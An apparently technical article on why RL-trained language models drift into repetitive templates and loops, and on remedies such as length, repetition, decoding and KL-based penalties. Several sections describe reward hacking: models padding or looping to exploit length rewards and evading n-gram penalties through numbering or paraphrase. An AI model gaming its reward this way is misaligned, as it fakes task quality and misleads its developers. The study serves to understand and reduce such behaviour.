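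In the runs with neither penalty (λ = β = 0), the two versions earned the same reward, yet the models ended up using the short one anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed. Equally good responses therefore didn't keep their original odds here. Chance probably gave one version a lead that training then amplified, roughly as Sinha and colleagues' formula predicts. A template can thus take over without a KL penalty even if it earns no extra reward.

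A preference for short wording also spread to constructions that the models had not practiced. They became more likely to drop "that" after "so" and "sure". Only the models trained without the KL penalty came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house". Their use of passives and "in order to" didn't change with or without the penalty. Clark and colleagues plotted n-gram statistics for the trained models' answers to 40 unrelated prompts, but drew no conclusion about the KL penalty from them.

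### Habits made of rare phrases

The same study compared text from nine leading models, including several versions of Claude and GPT-5.6, with human writing. All nine used more rare n-grams than people do. Their text also contained more rare n-grams than paraphrases of it, which Clark and colleagues made by translating the text into Japanese and back. The comparison with paraphrases is weaker evidence, since machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording regardless of who wrote the original. In the Olmo family of open models, the difference between original and paraphrase grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and again to the reasoning model, which suggests that it comes from the later stages of training.

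Many of a model's verbal habits are phrases that are common in human text, such as "I hope this helps!", but others are rare or absent there. In one coding session, Claude Opus 5 used the phrase "verified red" four times, and that pair of words never occurs in the human text that Clark and colleagues used for comparison. Mentions of goblins are also uncommon in human answers to technical questions.

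A reference model can assign a high probability to a phrase that people rarely use. Its developers may have fine-tuned it on text from earlier models that often used the phrase, or the phrase may already have appeared in the conversation, which makes it more likely to appear again. A phrase's frequency in human writing is therefore a poor predictor of how strongly a KL penalty discourages it.

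## Length penalties and repetition penalties

Most remedies for repetitive text change the reward, so they address the third premise, that the reward favors such text or fails to penalize it. Length penalties remove the reward gained by padding, and repetition penalties deduct reward for repeated n-grams. A few remedies instead change the sampling procedure or the reference model, but almost none of either kind prevent short templates.

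### A charge for every token

The simplest length penalty, which Clark and colleagues used in their experiment on wording, replaces the reward r with

r(x, y) − λL

where L is the number of tokens in the response and λ is the charge per token. In the formula for the best policy, this multiplies the weight of each response by e^(−λL/β). With λ = 0.001 and β = 0.05, an extra 100 tokens multiply a response's odds by e⁻², or about 0.14. If the reward model overrates padding by 0.1 per 100 tokens, this λ cancels the gain exactly, and padding goes back to its frequency under the reference model. A smaller λ leaves padding profitable, and a larger one also cuts explanations that readers need.

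A length penalty reduces looping mainly by making the policy less likely to start a loop. Suppose a loop earns no reward and the reference model continues it with probability 0.99 per token, adding about 100 tokens on average. With the same λ and β, the best policy's odds of starting the loop are about a third of the reference model's. If the reference model continues the loop with probability 0.999 per token, the best policy's odds are about a twentieth of the reference model's, because the loop would last longer.

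A length penalty hardly affects a short template. "I hope this helps!" has about five tokens, so with λ = 0.001 the penalty deducts 0.005. In an earlier example, a reward advantage of 0.1 raised the frequency of a stock closing from 10% to 45%, and this penalty would only lower the 45% to 43%. Canceling the advantage would require λ = 0.02, which would deduct 4 from the reward of a 200-token answer. A length penalty can even favor a template if the alternatives are longer. If "I'm sorry to hear that" has 6 tokens and a specific reply has 26, the penalty with λ = 0.001 raises the odds of the generic reply over the specific one by about 50%.

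Some developers penalize only length beyond a threshold, so that answers of ordinary length are not penalized. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, tried this on a 32-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice medical questions. The average response fell from 1,428 tokens to 245 and later rose to 465. Some of the short responses were poorly written or contained apparent hallucinations, and the researchers concluded that the penalty was suppressing reasoning the answers needed.

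A single threshold also ignores the fact that some problems need longer solutions than others. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, compare each solution with the shortest correct one that the model has found so far for the same problem. If that solution has h tokens, the length reward for a new one is

cos(min(πL/2h, π))

which is positive below h and negative above it. Wrong answers can't earn a positive length reward, and correct ones can't lose more than 0.7. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the average solution on three mathematics tests shrank from 7,710 to 3,937 tokens, while accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.2%. Part of that saving had nothing to do with the length reward, since training on correctness alone cut solutions to 5,674 tokens and raised accuracy to 66.0%.

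### Separating length from quality

Another approach is to remove the preference for length from the reward. In 2024 Chen and colleagues proposed ODIN, a reward model with two outputs whose sum has to predict people's choices. Extra loss terms push one output to correlate with length and the other not to. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second output, which is supposed to measure quality. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, also from 2024, leaves the reward model unchanged. It estimates the average score at each length from a set of scored responses, then subtracts the average for a response's length from that response's score.

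Both corrections can remove some deserved reward if they remove everything correlated with length, because a complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one. The newer reward models tested by Fein and colleagues sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one, probably because of overcorrection.

A lack of correlation with length also doesn't prevent a policy from raising the score by padding. Suppose a quality score peaks at 200 tokens and falls off evenly on both sides. On data spread evenly around 200 tokens, the score has no correlation with length, yet a policy can raise it by padding a 100-token answer. Neither method addresses a stock phrase that adds five tokens, because the phrase's effect on the score has little to do with length.

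*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ODIN with several other methods on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A larger language model judged the win rate, which is how often the policy's answers beat those of the supervised model it started from. With ODIN, the reward kept rising during training while the win rate fell. This would be expected if the reward model had flaws unrelated to length, though the result comes from a small model and an automatic judge.

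### Capping the reward

The method that Fu and colleagues recommend keeps the reward model's preferences but limits how much reward any response can earn. For each prompt they take one or more responses from the reference model, score them, and define the reward as the average of

σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Under the usual model of preferences, this is the probability that people would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. It always lies between 0 and 1, and it averages 0.5 for the reference model's own responses. A policy can therefore gain at most 0.5 on average, so by the same argument as for other bounded rewards,

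KL(π*‖ρ) ≤ 0.5/β

At β = 0.05 the limit is 10 nats. The cap flattens large differences in reward. Raising the lead over the reference response from 3 to 6 adds 3 units to the original reward, enough to offset the penalty on 60 nats, but only 0.045 after the sigmoid, which offsets 0.9 nats. A frame like "stubbornly postponees", at about 250 nats, could survive only if β were 0.002 or less.

For patterns that add fewer nats, the value of β matters more than the cap. The ten-copy loop from the worked example adds 17.4 nats. If it earned the full gain of 0.5, the best policy at β = 0.05 would loop in fewer than one response in 1,000. At β = 0.01, the limit on the divergence is 50 nats, and the policy would loop in almost every response.

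Small reward differences also shrink, because the sigmoid has a slope of only 1/4 at zero. If a stock closing has an advantage of 0.1, the sigmoid reduces it to 0.025, so at β = 0.05 the closing's frequency rises from 10% to 15% instead of 45%. A small advantage in helpfulness shrinks in the same way, and a developer who lowers β to restore its effect will also make the closing more frequent again.

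Fu and colleagues' experiments support capping the reward in general. Without the sigmoid, setting a maximum reward raised the win rate, as did increasing β from 0.01 to 0.1. On a public benchmark, the sigmoid reward beat the alternatives by at least 5 percentage points. It also stayed stable over two passes through the data, although they expect reward hacking to set in with long enough training. They didn't measure repetition separately.

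One of the failed methods also clipped the reward to within one standard deviation of its running average. Clipping didn't help, possibly because the limit rises with the policy's rewards. A cap has to be fixed relative to something the policy can't change, such as the reference model's responses.

### Counting repeated n-grams

A repetition penalty lowers the reward for repeated text directly. A common version is

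penalty = 1 − (unique n-grams)/(total n-grams)

multiplied by some weight. "I love oranges I love oranges" contains four 3-grams: "I love oranges", "love oranges I", "oranges I love" and "I love oranges" again. Three of the four are unique, so the penalty is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Adly and colleagues used a penalty based on this ratio, with 3-grams of words, after they had replaced their length penalty.

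The ratio rises quickly and then levels off. For a sentence of 20 different words, the penalty is 0.47 for two copies in a row, 0.90 for ten and 0.98 for fifty. With a weight of 1, the penalty for ten copies is close to their KL penalty of 0.87 at β = 0.05 in the worked example. But both penalties come mostly from the first few copies, so neither puts much pressure on a policy that is already looping to stop.

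Text without repetition also dilutes the ratio. If a response has 1,000 words without any repeated 3-gram and ends with ten copies of a 10-word sentence, the penalty is only 0.08. A deduction for each repeated token avoids both problems because it grows with the length of the loop, whatever else the response contains.

### A length reward that produced loops

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, adopted a per-token penalty after their length reward caused repetition. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on long solutions from a reasoning model. When they then gave it a reward of 1 for each correct answer to a mathematics problem, its solutions grew until they hit the length limit, and accuracy during training collapsed.

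They therefore made the reward depend on length as well. With the limit at 14,336 tokens and x the fraction of the limit that a solution uses, the rewards were

- correct answer: 1 + ½[1 + cos(πx)], which falls from 2 to 1 as the solution gets longer
- wrong answer: −5[1 + cos(πx)], which rises from −10 to 0
- solution that reaches the limit: −10

(The formula printed in the paper has the two ends of the curve swapped.) The second line was meant to make the model think longer about problems it was getting wrong. At first it worked well, and both length and accuracy became more stable. But with more training, the model began to lengthen its solutions to hard problems by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer approaches.

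The numbers explain the temptation. A wrong solution that uses a quarter of the limit scores −8.5, and one that uses three quarters scores −1.5. More generally, suppose that the model answers a problem correctly with probability p regardless of length, and write c for ½[1 + cos(πx)], which falls from 1 to 0 as the solution grows. The average reward is

p(1 + c) − 10(1 − p)c = p + (11p − 10)c

If p is below 10/11, the second term is negative, so making c smaller raises the reward. Longer solutions therefore get more reward on every problem that the model gets right less than 91% of the time, even if the extra text is useless, as long as they stay under the limit. This fits the researchers' observation that the pressure toward longer solutions was stronger when accuracy was low.

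The KL penalty, with β = 0.01, was far too weak to prevent this. Going from a quarter to three quarters of the limit gains about 7 units of reward, enough to offset about 700 nats of KL. Spread over the 7,168 added tokens, that is almost 0.1 nats per token. A loop would therefore increase reward net of the penalty even if the reference model gave each repeated token a probability of only 0.91, and deep inside a loop the probability is usually higher. The loops may well have added little KL, but they would have appeared here even if they had added a fair amount.

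### Penalizing the repeated tokens

The remedy was to deduct 0.05 for every token in a repeated 40-gram. A second copy of a 20-token sentence brings no penalty because no run of 40 tokens has recurred yet. The third copy triggers the penalty for itself and the second, a total of 2 units, and each further copy adds 1. Ten copies bring the penalty to 9 units, more than the 7 that the longer wrong solution gained.

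Yeo and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in whether they used a repetition penalty. The run with the penalty did better on the benchmarks and produced shorter solutions. They also found that applying the penalty to the repeated tokens worked better than deducting a single amount from the whole response, presumably because the training signal then identified which part of the response was at fault.

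The discount factor, γ, determines how precisely the penalty targets those tokens. In reinforcement learning, a token is credited or penalized for later rewards, and a reward l tokens away is multiplied by γ^l. With γ = 1, the first line of a solution is penalized in full for a loop 5,000 tokens later. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 tokens away counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 tokens away counts for less than 1%. Yeo and colleagues changed the training algorithm so that the repetition penalty and the answer reward could have different discount factors. The table gives the accuracy in percent, with the answer reward's discount factor set to 1.

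| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| Penalty with γ = 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| Penalty with γ = 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| Penalty with γ = 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |

A slight discount was best on three of the four tests, but the differences were small and γ = 0.99 was worse than no discount on three of the four tests, so the evidence for careful placement of the penalty is modest. Discounting the reward for the answer was clearly harmful. With both discounts at 0.99, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 47.9%, lower than before reinforcement learning, as the model abandoned approaches too quickly.

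The per-token repetition penalty complements a KL penalty, which discourages starting a loop but barely penalizes continuing one. If the reference model gives a repeated token a probability of 0.99, the KL penalty at β = 0.01 deducts about 0.0001 for it, while the repetition penalty deducts 0.05.

A gentler length reward might remove some of the need for a repetition penalty. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, first tried a reward that rose in proportion to length, and by step 54 the length limit was cutting off 52.9% of the solutions. They then used a reward that rises until a solution reaches half the limit and falls after that:

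- up to half the limit: 1 − (1 − 2x)²
- beyond half the limit: 1 − 8(x − 0.5)²

Solutions in a valid format earned another reward of 1, and the reward did not depend on whether the answers were correct. A 7-billion-parameter model nevertheless averaged 56.8% on three mathematics tests, compared with 53.0% after training on correct answers. The longest repeated string in its solutions shrank within 15 steps and stayed short on average.

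Some solutions contain loops that the average does not show. Xin and colleagues print one that keeps starting over with "Let's solve it step by step again", and they suspect that the model was exploiting the length reward. The model could still do this when a solution was shorter than half the length limit. Doubling a solution from 768 to 1,536 tokens raised the reward by 0.25, which at their β of 0.001 offsets the penalty on 250 nats of KL divergence.

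### Accuracy lost to a repetition penalty

Huang and colleagues adapted a repetition penalty from Yeo and colleagues. Their penalty is the number of tokens in repeated 3-grams divided by the length of the response, and they subtracted it from the reward with a weight of 1. This table compares training with their usual length reward, with and without the repetition penalty.

| Test | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Tokens without penalty | Tokens with penalty |
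|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 79.1% | 73.6% | 661 | 404 |
| MATH500 | 81.1% | 73.1% | 2,978 | 2,782 |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 26.6% | 17.7% | 8,171 | 6,996 |

Accuracy fell by 5.5, 8.0 and 8.9 points, and on the hardest test the model gave a third fewer correct answers. Shorter solutions can't be the only reason, because on MATH500 they shrank by just 7% while accuracy fell by 8 points.

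The more likely cause is that the penalty applied to repetition that the solutions needed. Someone solving an equation writes "x + 1" again in almost every line, and checking a result means restating it. Longer solutions repeat more of their 3-grams, so the penalty is largest on hard problems, which need longer solutions. The 40-grams that Yeo and colleagues penalized rarely recur unless a model copies whole passages. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the model and the placement of the penalty, so they don't prove that n-gram length made the difference.

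Huang and colleagues suspect that the repetition penalty was too strong, and they suggest longer n-grams and a smaller weight. The smaller weight might help less than expected. They sampled two solutions per problem and used GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of the two and divides by their standard deviation. If both solutions are wrong, or both are correct, their rewards differ only because of length and repetition, and the division scales any difference to the same size. A lower weight would make repetition count for less relative to length, but on problems that the model always fails, it would still be trained only to write shorter and less repetitive solutions.

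Repetition is often necessary outside mathematics too. A program calls the same function in many places, and a medical answer has to use the same drug name throughout. A penalty could allow for this by applying only to repetition beyond what good answers to similar questions contain. This would require a collection of good answers, and the comparison would have to account for length.

### Repetition that counting misses

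A policy can avoid an n-gram penalty by repeating a point in different words. "The room was clean. Our bedroom was spotless. Everything looked tidy" makes one point three times without repeating a 3-gram. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, since each sentence is ordinary English and restating a point is common.

Duan and colleagues found that reasoning models often repeat the same reasoning in varied wording before they begin to loop word for word. An n-gram penalty takes effect only once the word-for-word looping begins, which is a practical problem for these models. The penalty could even prolong the varied repetition by making it earn more reward than exact repetition.

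A model can also easily evade a penalty on very long n-grams by making small changes. Suppose it numbers its repeated checks: "Check 1", then the same 18 tokens, "Check 2", then the same 18 tokens again. Because the numbers change, no run of 40 tokens repeats exactly, so the 40-gram penalty is zero. The loop may still add little KL divergence, because Yan and colleagues found that a repeated phrase becomes more likely even when the words around it change. A 3-gram penalty would catch the numbered checks, but it also has the drawbacks that Huang and colleagues measured. Developers could combine a small penalty on 3-grams with a larger one on long passages, though a paraphrase would escape both.

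Counting repetition within a single response doesn't detect templates, so a penalty has to compare responses to different prompts, as the frame-filling rule in *The Summary Loop* does. A more general penalty would count how many prompts in a batch lead to the same phrase and compare that with the reference model's rate. The penalty would have to vary between responses to the same prompt, because GRPO cancels any amount they all share.

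*Gazal-R1* was trained without a KL penalty, but with a 3-gram repetition penalty, the length reward of Yeo and colleagues, and a reward for the right format. Around step 526, the model began to add meaningless phrases and put almost every word in bold despite these rewards. The repetition penalty also increased at that point, so some of the filler was repetitive enough for the penalty to detect. The model recovered with further training. Adly and colleagues credit the recovery partly to the mix of rewards, but they didn't test the rewards one at a time.

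### Decoding penalties

Developers can also suppress repetition when they sample text, without touching the reward. The best-known decoding penalty comes from Keskar and colleagues, who introduced it in 2019 with a language model called CTRL. A model computes a score, or logit, for each token, and the probabilities are proportional to e^logit. The decoding penalty divides the logit of every token that has already appeared by a constant, typically about 1.2. (Most programs multiply instead if the logit is negative, so that the token always becomes less likely.)

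Suppose that the next token in a loop has a logit of 12 and a probability of 0.99, and treat all other tokens as a single alternative with a logit of 7.4. A repetition penalty of 1.2 divides 12 by 1.2 to give 10, which lowers the probability to 0.93. If every token in a 20-token sentence is affected this way, the chance of repeating the sentence exactly falls from 82% to 24%.

A stricter method forbids any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text. With 3-grams, the program could never write "I love oranges" twice. Both methods also suppress words that have to recur, such as "the" or the name of a variable. *Penalty Decoding* (Zhu et al.) reduces this problem by penalizing only tokens that appeared recently.

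A decoding penalty applied after training addresses none of the three premises. It leaves the reward, the reference model and the policy unchanged, so the repetition returns when the decoding settings change. Applying the penalty during training makes loops rare in the sampled text, so the policy gets little training signal to avoid them. The samples also no longer come from the policy's distribution, which biases the estimates of the gradient and the KL divergence unless the training code corrects for it.

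### Stopping a loop by its low surprisal

Loops incur little KL penalty because their tokens are predictable, which also makes them easy to detect. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model MiniMax-M1, the Chinese company MiniMax describes stopping a response during reinforcement learning once 3,000 tokens in a row have each had a probability above 0.99. MiniMax had found that very long, repetitive responses could destabilize training, and that matching strings didn't work well because the repetition took so many forms.

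Ordinary text would almost never trigger this rule. Three thousand tokens with probabilities above 0.99 have a total surprisal of at most about 30 nats, compared with 6,000 for ordinary text at 2 nats per token. The rule doesn't depend on what is being repeated, so it can catch a loop that contains a counter, as long as the numbers are predictable. It may also wrongly stop a model that is copying a long file, because copied text is very predictable.

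The threshold makes the rule conservative. A single token with a probability of 0.98 restarts the count, so a loop with slightly varied wording can go on indefinitely. A loop that ends after 2,000 tokens is too short to trigger the rule, and templates are far too short to trigger it.

Stopping a response saves computation, but whether it trains the policy to avoid loops depends on how training uses the truncated response. If the response counts as a failure because it has no final answer, the rule works as a penalty on loops and addresses the third premise. Some developers instead leave truncated responses out of the training loss, as Adly and colleagues did to reduce noise. A response that loops until it reaches the limit then has no direct influence on the policy, and any repetition penalty on it is lost, so this choice can exempt the loops that a developer would most like to penalize.

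### Training a model against repetition

The first premise, that the reference model finds repeated text likely, is also open to change. In 2019 Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training, which adds a second term to the usual loss for predicting the next token:

−log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over unwanted tokens c, such as those already in the text, excluding the correct next token. Each term grows with the probability the model gives c, so training lowers that probability. A second version samples text from the model and applies the same term to tokens in repeated n-grams.

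DITTO is the method by which Xu and colleagues trained the less repetitive model described earlier, the one that crowdworkers preferred. They build training examples by repeating a sentence many times, and they train the model to give each copy a lower probability than the one before. For every token, the loss is

−log(1 − |p(token in copy n) − d × p(same token in copy n − 1)|)

where d is a number below 1. The loss is zero when the probability in each copy is exactly d times the probability in the previous one. DITTO therefore reverses the self-reinforcement effect, whereas unlikelihood training penalizes earlier tokens more broadly.

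Both methods were designed to improve the text a model writes, but a model trained with either could also serve as the reference model in a KL penalty. In the worked example, ten copies of a 20-token sentence added 17.4 nats. If the reference model had instead learned DITTO's target perfectly, with d = 0.5, a surprisal of 2 nats per token in the first copy would rise to 2.7 in the second, 3.4 in the third and so on. A policy that always wrote all ten copies would then have a divergence of about 984 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty would be 49 units of reward instead of 0.87.

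A real model would fall short of that target, but it wouldn't have to come close. If each repeat were only as unlikely as a repeated sentence in Wikipedia, at 8.5 nats, nine repeats would add 77 nats and reduce the reward by 3.8 units. The penalty would also keep growing with the length of the loop, because later copies would no longer add almost nothing to it.

No published experiment seems to use such a reference model. The closest work may be *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021), which combined unlikelihood training with a reinforcement learning reward against repetition. It examined how much the resulting model repeated itself, but not how much a loop adds to the KL penalty.

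Training the reference model to give repeated sentences a low probability would be a narrower fix than the pessimistic reference model of Cohen and colleagues, but developers already know how to do it. The KL penalty would then also discourage a song's refrain, and perhaps a repeated equation, depending on how far the training generalizes beyond whole sentences. The penalty on templated text would not change.

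Developers could instead apply a decoding penalty to the reference model's probabilities when they compute the log ratio, which needs no retraining. In the example with a logit of 12, the reference probability of a repeated token falls from 0.99 to 0.93, and its surprisal rises from 0.01 to 0.07 nats. The last 140 tokens of the ten-copy loop would then add about 10 nats instead of 1.4. The penalty would also raise the surprisal of "the" and other common words, so developers would probably have to limit it to tokens that continue a long repeated passage.

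Researchers could test this idea with two runs, one that uses the DITTO-trained model only in the KL penalty and one that uses it only as the starting point. The same kind of comparison would settle the CommonGen case. Both runs would need a reward that favors length, as in Yeo and colleagues' experiments, because the two reference models might give the same result if there were no incentive to loop.
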